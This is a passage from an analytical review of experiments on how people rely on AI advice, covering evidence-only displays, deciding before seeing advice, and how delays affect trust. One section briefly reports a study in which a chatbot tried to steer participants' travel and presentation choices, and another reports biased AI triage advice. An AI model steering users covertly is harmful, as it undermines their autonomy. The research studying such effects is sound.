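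His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system narrows these to three and lets the doctor explore each one. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the doctor sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

Miller's case for showing evidence without a recommendation rests partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller intends this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that the approach probably takes more effort.

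Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price from six facts such as age and location. The AI measured how strongly each fact supported each price level. For a high price, the formula is:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the price is high / probability of the fact if it is not)

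A positive weight supports a high price and a negative weight counts against it. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for and against it, another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence on all three price levels. By design, the AI was wrong about half of the houses. The table shows how often people who couldn't see the AI's answer reached the same one.

| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when the AI was right |
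|---|---|---|
| Answer and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, no answer | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three price levels, no answer | 53.3% | 24.4% |

When people did not see the AI's answer, they made the same mistakes as the AI about 20 percentage points less often. But those who saw evidence on only one price level had trouble telling which level it referred to, so they often ignored it and missed many right answers. People who saw the evidence on all three levels could compare them, and their probability estimates were the most accurate of the three groups. They were still vulnerable to misleading evidence. For one house with a high price, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and everyone chose medium.

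Later tests have been less favourable. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by their average squared distance from the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People who saw only the AI's recommendation averaged 0.173, and those without AI 0.200. People who could click to see evidence for and against averaged 0.230, the worst of the five groups. With only four estimates per person, these differences could be due to chance. As Miller had feared, only 63% of the people who could click for evidence did so every time. Showing the evidence automatically gave a better average (0.185), but not better than the recommendation alone.

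In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. People who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

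Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", which could lead to more false accusations in a criminal investigation. But people without AI had a threshold of 1.16, on a scale where 0 favours neither answer, so they were strongly inclined to say "no". Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, closer to neutral. Whether that is a bias or a correction depends on how often themes are present and which error does more harm.

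### When withholding the answer pays

The break-even rule implies that withholding the AI's answer helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the quotations were about 19 points more accurate than people who saw the full output when the AI was wrong, and 6.7 points less accurate when it was right. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, the two designs would break even at an accuracy of 19 / (19 + 6.7), or 74%. On that assumption, hiding the answer would help on the low-confidence sentences, where the AI was 60.5% accurate, but not over all sentences, where it was 87.7% accurate.

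By the same calculation, the break-even point for house prices is at most 76% when people see evidence on all three price levels. It is probably lower, because some people who avoided the AI's wrong answer will have chosen another wrong one. When people see evidence on the hidden answer alone, the break-even point is at most 46%, so that design would reduce accuracy even with an AI that is right only half the time.

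People lose little by not seeing the recommendation when the evidence makes the right answer plain, as the fact about avocados did. Leaving it out protects them from the AI's errors only if the evidence is still sound when the AI's conclusion is wrong. Accurate quotations can meet both conditions, but evidence on a single unnamed house price met neither. People must also know enough to interpret the evidence, but not so much that it adds nothing. It seems to have added nothing for the practised fact-checkers.

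Helping people learn can justify withholding an AI's answer, even when this makes their decisions somewhat less accurate. A medical school could reasonably hide an accurate AI's diagnoses in practice cases, where a student's mistake harms nobody. If a clinic hid the same AI's diagnoses, patients would suffer when doctors missed conditions that the AI had correctly identified.

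## Does it help to decide before seeing the advice?

Designers who delay an AI's recommendation until people have recorded a decision hope to protect them from its mistakes without hiding its right answers.

### What a first decision changes

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer keeps that answer from anchoring how a person reads the evidence. It also lets them see when they disagree with the AI. In the diabetes task, someone who has recorded a "no" and then sees the AI's "yes" has a reason to look again. Someone who sees the "yes" from the start may never notice that they would have said "no".

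But people can also stick with the recorded "no" when the AI is right. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons people resist changing a decision. They don't want to waste the effort they have spent, they feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their decision, and they favour evidence for what they already believe. People also tend to regret a decision more if they reversed it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

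*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched expert judgement. This can be rational, because if you are usually right, an adviser who agrees with you is probably right too. But it means that people whose first answer was wrong, who most need the advice, give it the least weight.

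### Three ways to interrupt quick acceptance

Doctors have long used cognitive forcing functions such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would find the carbohydrate source 10% of the time and the best swap about 1% of the time.

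A simulated AI found the main carbohydrate source in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest source, which contained few carbohydrates. It explained its suggestions by listing four replacements, each with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs withheld the same suggestion and explanation at first. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's help and could then change it. In another, they saw the help only if they clicked a button. In the third, they saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the help appeared. Another group worked without AI.

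Each participant used two designs, chosen at random, and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people and analysed 199. They excluded 49 who had repeatedly picked ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who had used only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out.

| Main carbohydrate source identified | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
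|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The middle row is an estimate from the other two, given that the AI was right on nine questions out of 12.)

When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 41 percentage points lower with ordinary explanations than when they worked alone. Forcing reduced that gap by 19 points. People copied the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% of the time with forcing. In both groups, they chose some other wrong ingredient about a quarter of the time.

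Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve decisions overall, but accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between forcing and ordinary explanations. The results look similar for the best swap, which is much harder to find. People found it 35% of the time with ordinary explanations and 33% with forcing. When the AI was wrong, they found it 3% of the time with ordinary explanations and 9% with forcing.

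Later papers don't always describe this experiment correctly. Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary suggests that people with forcing did no better than people without AI, but the difference (57% versus 42%) was significant. Fogliato and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first, but Buçinca and colleagues showed this effect only for the three forcing designs combined.

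The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, but a sizeable difference could have gone unnoticed, because only about 44 people used each one and together they gave about 130 answers to questions where the AI was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that interrupting people helps when the AI is wrong, but it can't show that making a first decision is what helps. People who only waited recorded no first answer, and testing the effect of the wait itself would require varying only the wait.

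### What forcing costs when the AI is right

The estimates in the table suggest that forcing made people about 5 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled most of the gain. Over 12 questions, people with ordinary explanations made about 2.5 mistakes where the AI was right and 2.8 where it was wrong. People with forcing made about 3.0 and 2.2, so the total hardly changed.

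By the break-even rule, a gain of 19 points and a loss of 5 balance when the AI is right 79% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a 60% accurate AI, forcing would raise their overall accuracy by almost 5 points. With the 87% accurate diabetes model, forcing would lower their accuracy by about 2 points. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages and the 5-point loss could be due to chance.

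Someone who always copied the AI's choice of ingredient would have been right 75% of the time, far more often than any of the groups. These participants found the main source only 42% of the time when working alone, so rejecting right advice was about as big a problem for them as accepting wrong advice. Forcing can do little to reduce such rejections because it gives people no new information about which advice is right.

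### Who benefits, and who objects

In *To Trust or to Think*, people gave forcing designs and ordinary explanations similar ratings on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with ordinary explanations, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the task no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). The paper is often cited for a trade-off between what works and what people like, and the people who did best when the AI was wrong did tend to be those who trusted and liked their design least.

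Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median score on a short need-for-cognition questionnaire. They concluded that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking and warned that it could widen the gap between these people and others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* repeats the conclusion as an established finding, although the numbers support it only modestly.

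| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Found the best swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Both groups improved at finding the carbohydrate source, by 21 and 17 points. For the best swap, the improvement was significant only in the group with a high need for cognition. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it seems, because an effect can be significant in only one group even when the two groups' effects don't differ significantly.

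More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that with ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking copied the AI's wrong ingredient more often than people who don't. They may have read the explanation carefully and found it sensible. People who don't enjoy thinking made more mistakes of their own. They chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested 38% of the time, compared with 16% for those who do. So a group can have a low rate of overreliance because its members make other mistakes instead of copying the AI's.

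Forcing also made people with a high need for cognition trust the AI less (3.56, down from 3.89) and want to use the system less (3.44, down from 3.75). Both drops were significant, while the other group's ratings barely changed. If this holds more widely, the people most likely to complain about a compulsory pause are among those it helps.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Experts may hold on to their judgements more firmly than online workers, who have little reason to defend a guess about carbohydrates. Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which provides pet healthcare. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses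 before seeing the output and could then revise them.

A finding scored at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one at 61%, but only the second is flagged, so comparing findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off makes it possible to measure the influence of the flag itself. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if they saw the AI's output from the start, and 11 points more likely if they had already decided. The flag was the same in both cases, so whether radiologists decided before seeing the advice probably explains much of the difference, though with groups this small, differences between individual radiologists also affect the result.

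Deciding first made a bigger difference for less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed no urgent care, radiologists reported it 76% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 65% of the time when they decided first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more of their own effort into the critical findings.

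The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, and changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and their final answers still differed from the AI's on 11%. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement, and the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of those that remained.

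The radiologists may have had better reasons than this suggests. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 other radiologists had reported it, and they deliberately chose images on which the panel had disagreed. The radiologists also had to go back through 33 answers per image to make revisions, which is more work than changing one diagnosis.

Radiologists' overall accuracy was 91% when they saw the advice immediately and 90% when they decided first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trade-off is clearer for findings that experts were expected to agree on most.

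| Accuracy on the less disputed findings | Immediate advice | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The pattern resembles the one in the carbohydrate task, but the changes are smaller. Deciding first raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 points when the AI was right, so the two effects would cancel out with an AI that is right 67% of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, deciding first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

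Deciding first didn't reduce false alarms either, even for findings that the lead radiologist had marked as dangerous to report when absent because the animal might get unnecessary treatment. For these findings, the AI gave a false alarm in 4% of cases, radiologists with immediate advice in 7% and radiologists who decided first in 9%. These differences are also small, but they go against the idea that deciding first is more cautious. When people make more false alarms than the AI, limiting its influence on them doesn't remove their own false alarms.

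Fogliato and colleagues expected that deciding first would take longer, but both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average. Radiologists who decided first often spent little time on the AI's output. They were also less inclined to consult someone else. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the advice immediately. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%, although some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Deciding first is partly meant to make disagreement with the AI visible, but these radiologists seem to have noticed it without pursuing it further.

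The radiologists who had to decide before seeing the advice didn't much like the arrangement. They called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the group that saw the advice immediately. When asked whether the AI made them faster, they averaged 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in fields such as healthcare may be more willing than consumers to accept designs that slow them down. These radiologists' responses give that view little support. However, no dog's treatment depended on their decisions, and they might be more willing to be slowed down if it did.

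The two experiments suggest that some people stick to a first answer much more than others. Without AI, Buçinca and colleagues' participants correctly identified the carbohydrate source 49% of the time on the questions that the AI got wrong. If the people who decided first started at that level and ended near the 27% average for the forcing designs, many of them gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The radiologists kept theirs about 95% of the time. Deciding first may therefore do little to protect people from wrong advice when they lack confidence in a task, while confident people can be hard to correct once they have decided.

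Earlier experiments with lay people don't settle which order is better. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen (2019) found a marginal gain in accuracy when people made a prediction before they saw an algorithm's. Fogliato and other colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 and found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy.

### Biased advice about mental health

Forcing doesn't always reduce the influence of bad advice. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. None of the three reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and they failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, as Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog*.

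A different remedy worked better in an earlier experiment on a similar problem. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI attached a descriptive flag to the case instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

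No one has compared forcing with descriptive flags in a single experiment, so we can't yet say that flags work where forcing fails. They plausibly might, because people in a forcing design are still shown a recommendation. Those with no clear reason to reject it may think for longer and still follow it. A flag leaves people to choose the action themselves, much as evidence without a verdict does in fact-checking.

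In a different setting, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from requiring extra effort. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices. A warning at the moment of steering lowered the share of choices that followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the share was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either figure. However, the groups had only about 30 people each, and writing a response to a warning isn't the same as deciding before seeing the advice.

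Repeated forcing may make matters worse. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing increased automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Buçinca and colleagues couldn't have seen much of this, because they gave participants only 12 scored questions with each design and excluded the most careless participants.

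### When people have to ask for advice

A button that reveals the AI's answer is the mildest forcing design. It relies on people to try the question themselves and ask only when they need help. It also lets them admit that they don't know, instead of giving their own answer or the AI's.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the option of declining to answer in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could always decline. Some could ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, for its answer in the first four experiments, or saw its answer automatically in the fifth. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so that people couldn't gain by following it. In three of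 the experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
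| 2, on request, with incentives | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, on request, with incentives | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, displayed | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, displayed, with incentives | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people had access to the AI, they almost never answered "I don't know", whether or not they had to ask for its answer. They also gave fewer right answers, so some of them must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

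The button made little difference because people usually pressed it. Without incentives, they asked for advice on an average of 5.4 out of six questions in experiment 2 and 5.3 in experiment 3. With incentives, the averages were 4.9 and 4.5. Results with the button in experiment 3 were slightly better than results with automatic advice in experiment 4, but the two experiments used different groups of people, so the gap could have other causes.

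Incentives helped only partly. They made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, apparently because people asked for advice less often or overrode it more. They also brought back a few "I don't know" answers in experiments 3 and 4, but not in experiment 2. Even then, people answered far too often. In experiment 3, those with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong. Since they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they lost about 36 cents over six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents.

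Despite these losses, people were sensible to answer, given what they believed. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, people with incentives and access to the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. An incentive to be accurate makes people act on their beliefs more carefully, but they can't learn from the incentive alone that the AI is wrong.

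Because the AI was almost always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people say "I don't know" too rarely in ordinary use. With an accurate AI, fewer "I don't know" answers would be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues note that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the film questions correctly. The experiments show that people said "I don't know" less often even without any sign that the AI was reliable.

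Deciding first may protect people least on the questions they know least about, though nobody tested this here. Someone who has recorded "green" for the turtle can compare that answer with the AI's, but someone who has recorded "I don't know" has no answer to defend and no conflict to notice, so they can simply adopt the AI's.

### Which mistakes matter more

When an AI is accurate, whether to require people to decide before seeing its advice depends on how much harm different mistakes do. In the carbohydrate task, requiring this gained an estimated 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. With an 87% accurate AI, the requirement is worthwhile if a mistake on a case the AI gets wrong does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on a case it gets right. With the radiologists' gain of 4 points, loss of 2, and 94% accurate AI, the harm would have to be almost eight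 times as great.

Some settings may meet that condition. A hospital may worry more about a hundred doctors repeating the same AI error than about a hundred scattered mistakes, because a shared error is harder to catch. Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which an auditor could use to spot a failing AI. Teaching is a weaker reason, since deciding first didn't help people learn in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments.

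## Does a wait or extra time help by itself?

Without the commitment, a compulsory first decision is just a delay. Researchers use "delay" to mean three different things, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict.

Delay can mean three things. The first is a plain wait before the advice appears. The second is extra time to answer. In the diabetes task, the AI's "yes" would be there from the start, but the person would have, say, 25 seconds to answer instead of ten. The third is perceived slowness, or how the person interprets the delay. People may think a "yes" that takes ten seconds to arrive is better considered than an instant one, or they may see the delay as a sign that the AI isn't working well. A wait or extra time gives people a chance to think about the patient, while perceived slowness changes only their opinion of the AI.

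### A pause before the advice

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found that people became better at assessing an algorithm's accuracy when it was slowed down. They had in mind decisions such as whether to consider someone for parole. Designers usually try to make software respond as fast as possible, which suits a word processor but perhaps not an algorithm that advises on such decisions.

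*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a master's thesis on the same question, reports online and in-person experiments with simple visual recognition tasks. Different groups worked with algorithms of different speeds. People followed slow algorithms more than fast ones when the algorithms were good, and somewhat less when they were bad. This is better than the pattern forcing designs seem to produce, where people reject more wrong advice but also more right advice.

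In interviews, the in-person participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task, comparing how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate. Requiring people to decide first is meant to prompt much the same comparison, but here nobody had to commit to an answer.

However, telling a good algorithm from a bad one is easier than finding the mistakes of a good one. A bad algorithm repeatedly makes noticeable mistakes, whereas the diabetes model is wrong about only four patients in 30. Visual tasks also suit a pause, because anyone can form an opinion about a picture. Someone who has never heard of HbA1c may look at a patient's profile for ten seconds and still have no opinion to compare with the AI's.

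### More time with the advice on screen

Rastogi and colleagues studied the effect of extra time after the advice appears. They drew on a theory of anchoring in which people start from the answer they have seen and adjust away from it step by step. Each step takes effort, so people stop when they reach a plausible answer. If the theory is right, people with more time should move further from a wrong answer.

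In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They had ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and the parents' jobs. After practising on 15 students and learning the right answers, they judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on until the time ran out. Everyone judged nine students at each time limit, with the limits in random order.

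To test whether more time helps people reject a wrong prediction, the researchers planted errors that participants knew enough to spot. They took eight students whose results the AI had predicted correctly, with moderate confidence, and showed participants the opposite prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

The researchers also wanted people to rely on the AI, so they described it as 85% accurate. This was true for the 15 practice students, whom they had chosen to produce that figure. On the full test data the AI was right 66.5% of the time, and with the planted errors only 58.3% of the predictions that participants saw were right. The experiment therefore shows how extra time affects people who overestimate the AI's accuracy. People with a more realistic estimate might have rejected more of the errors within 10 seconds, leaving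 fewer to catch with extra time.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, so each percentage is based on just 94 answers. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Fifteen extra seconds could therefore raise the percentage by as little as 1.5 points or as much as 27.

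People found the AI's own errors much harder to catch than the planted ones. Of the 28 predictions that the researchers left unchanged, 21 were right and seven were wrong. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of the 28, whatever the time limit. Even if all of those disagreements had been with wrong predictions, participants would still have accepted about 60% of the AI's real mistakes. A planted error contradicts the facts on the screen, so reading them carefully exposes it. A real error often happens because the facts themselves are misleading, so more time to read them may not help.

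The extra time may not have weakened anchoring at all. Ten seconds is short for reading ten facts, and people might have improved just as much with 25 seconds if there had been no AI prediction to anchor on. Rastogi and colleagues did not test different time limits without the AI, so the result may show only that people make worse decisions in a hurry.

Their second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether it helps to spend more time on cases where the AI has low confidence. If extra time never lowers accuracy on those cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones, it is best to spend the minimum on high-confidence cases and all the time saved on the others. Rastogi and colleagues allowed 10 seconds for each of 20 high-confidence students and 25 seconds for each of 20 low-confidence ones, an average of 17.5. They trained the AI on seven facts about each student and showed participants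 three more, including weekly study hours, so that people had information the AI lacked. Participants were again told that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right about only 60% of these students.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy on all students | Accuracy where the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
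| AI, time allotted at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with "low" or "high" confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone had almost no effect. When the AI was wrong with low confidence, people who had 25 seconds were right about 1 percentage point more often than people who had 17.5 seconds. Based on the slope from the first experiment, that much extra time should have added 7.5 points, or only 0.75 at the lower end of the slope's interval. A likely reason for the gap is that the second experiment used errors the AI made itself.

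People did significantly better on these cases only when the screen also showed the AI's confidence. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the improvement may have come entirely from the label. Even with both, people were 18 points less accurate than those who had the same 25 seconds and no AI. Neither the extra time nor the label removed most of the influence of the AI's wrong answer.

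The gain also made little difference overall. The AI was correct for 60% of all students and 70% of the high-confidence ones, so it must have been correct for half of the low-confidence ones. A 6.3-point gain on the ten low-confidence students it got wrong adds only about 1.6 points over all 40. The four groups with AI didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy.

Giving people more time for some cases than others may even have reduced their trust in the AI. When the AI was highly confident in its prediction about a student, people who got only 10 seconds agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random times. If less time means more anchoring, they should have agreed more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the AI because they got the long times only with its weakest predictions.

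### Slowness as a sign of quality

People draw such conclusions more directly when the AI itself seems slow. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants learned how long it had taken to forecast things such as students' success, product sales and football matches, and rated how accurate they thought the forecasts were. In most of the studies, participants read a phrase such as "immediately" or "after a long pause" rather than experiencing the delay themselves.

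The largest study, with 486 people, compared a human colleague with an algorithm as the source of sales forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average accuracy ratings were:

| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness made the colleague's forecasts look much better and the algorithm's look slightly worse. The penalty for slow algorithms seems to grow with experience. In a study of football predictions, where each person saw only fast or only slow ones, the gap between the two groups widened from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth.

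The penalty for slow predictions also affected choices with money at stake. Two hundred people each picked three of 12 football predictions and earned 5 pence for each pick that came true. The fast predictions had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds and the slow ones about 11 to 13. The researchers had assigned these times at random, so speed did not indicate which predictions would come true, but people still chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time.

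Efendić and colleagues argue that people judge slow humans and slow algorithms differently because of how hard they think the task is for each. About 81% of participants thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases but gave only the human credit for it. This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why it hurts. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may suspect a fault in the software.

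People sometimes rated slow forecasts higher than fast ones. When participants learned that a forecast was very difficult because it rested on only one or two pieces of information, they rated slow forecasts as more accurate, averaged over human and algorithmic sources. In a supplementary study, participants also rated slow forecasts higher when they came from an algorithm of average expertise.

A delay can make a language model's answers seem better. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o either to create something, such as a slogan, or to get advice, such as how to help a coworker who couldn't focus. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at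 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The other five ratings, including trust, didn't differ significantly, and neither did the number of prompts people wrote.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, when the software was actually holding text back until the assigned time had passed. Only five people described using the wait productively, for example to reread the instructions. Park's interviews suggest something very different, but Park's participants had a picture to judge during the wait, while Tan's had asked for help and had nothing to judge until it arrived. People may also describe more reflection to an interviewer than they would type into a survey.

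*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and can vote for the better answer. For some repeated questions, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored answer almost at once. Showing an answer at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points. In a separate comparison of 265 stored texts, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the same text superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

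Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the wait changes the chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Doubling the wait also lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. Follow-up questions are one way to probe an answer, so people may check a slow AI's answers less.

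### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between these studies.

| | Efendić and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Forecasting algorithm | GPT-4o | Many language models |
| Task | Predicting an outcome | Creating text or getting advice | Visitors' own questions |
| Delay | Mostly described | Experienced | Experienced |
| Outcome | Perceived accuracy, choice of predictions | Ratings of answers, use of the chatbot | Votes, follow-up questions |
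| Effect of slowness | Usually lower ratings | More thoughtful, no more trusted | No detectable gain in votes |

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different outcomes, since an AI can seem thoughtful without seeming right. Efendić and colleagues' participants also thought that slow algorithms had put in more effort, which is close to what Tan and colleagues' participants meant by thoughtful. Tan and colleagues' nearest measure to perceived accuracy was trust, which didn't change. The remaining disagreement is whether slowness carries a small penalty or has no detectable effect.

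Beliefs about difficulty may explain part of the remaining difference. People who think a machine can forecast sales with a quick calculation have no reason to value a slow forecast. They may think advising a coworker takes more work, even for an AI. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues didn't ask how difficult people thought the tasks were for the AI. Whether people notice the delay also matters. A phrase such as "after an extended period of time" draws attention to it, whereas a third of Tan and colleagues' participants didn't notice a 9-second wait.

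An experiment with a conventional advice-taking task complicates this account. In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) gave 116 students a financial incentive and advice from a fast or a slow AI. Students were less averse to the slow AI's advice, whether the task was meant to prompt quick or slow thinking. The kind of system and the difficulty of the task therefore can't fully explain how people react to a slow response. The safest conclusion is that people don't always interpret slowness the same way, and that a designer can't assume a pause will leave their opinion of the AI unchanged.

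### When a pause raises trust that the AI hasn't earned

A designer may add a pause so that people think for themselves, only for them to conclude that the AI has thought hard. Better thinking should make people follow right advice more and wrong advice less. A better impression of the AI should make them follow both more. When a pause does both at once, its benefit can hide the harm, as in this invented example:

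| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 50% |
| Pause improves thinking only | 83% | 40% |
| Pause improves the AI's image only | 86% | 56% |
| Pause does both | 89% | 46% |

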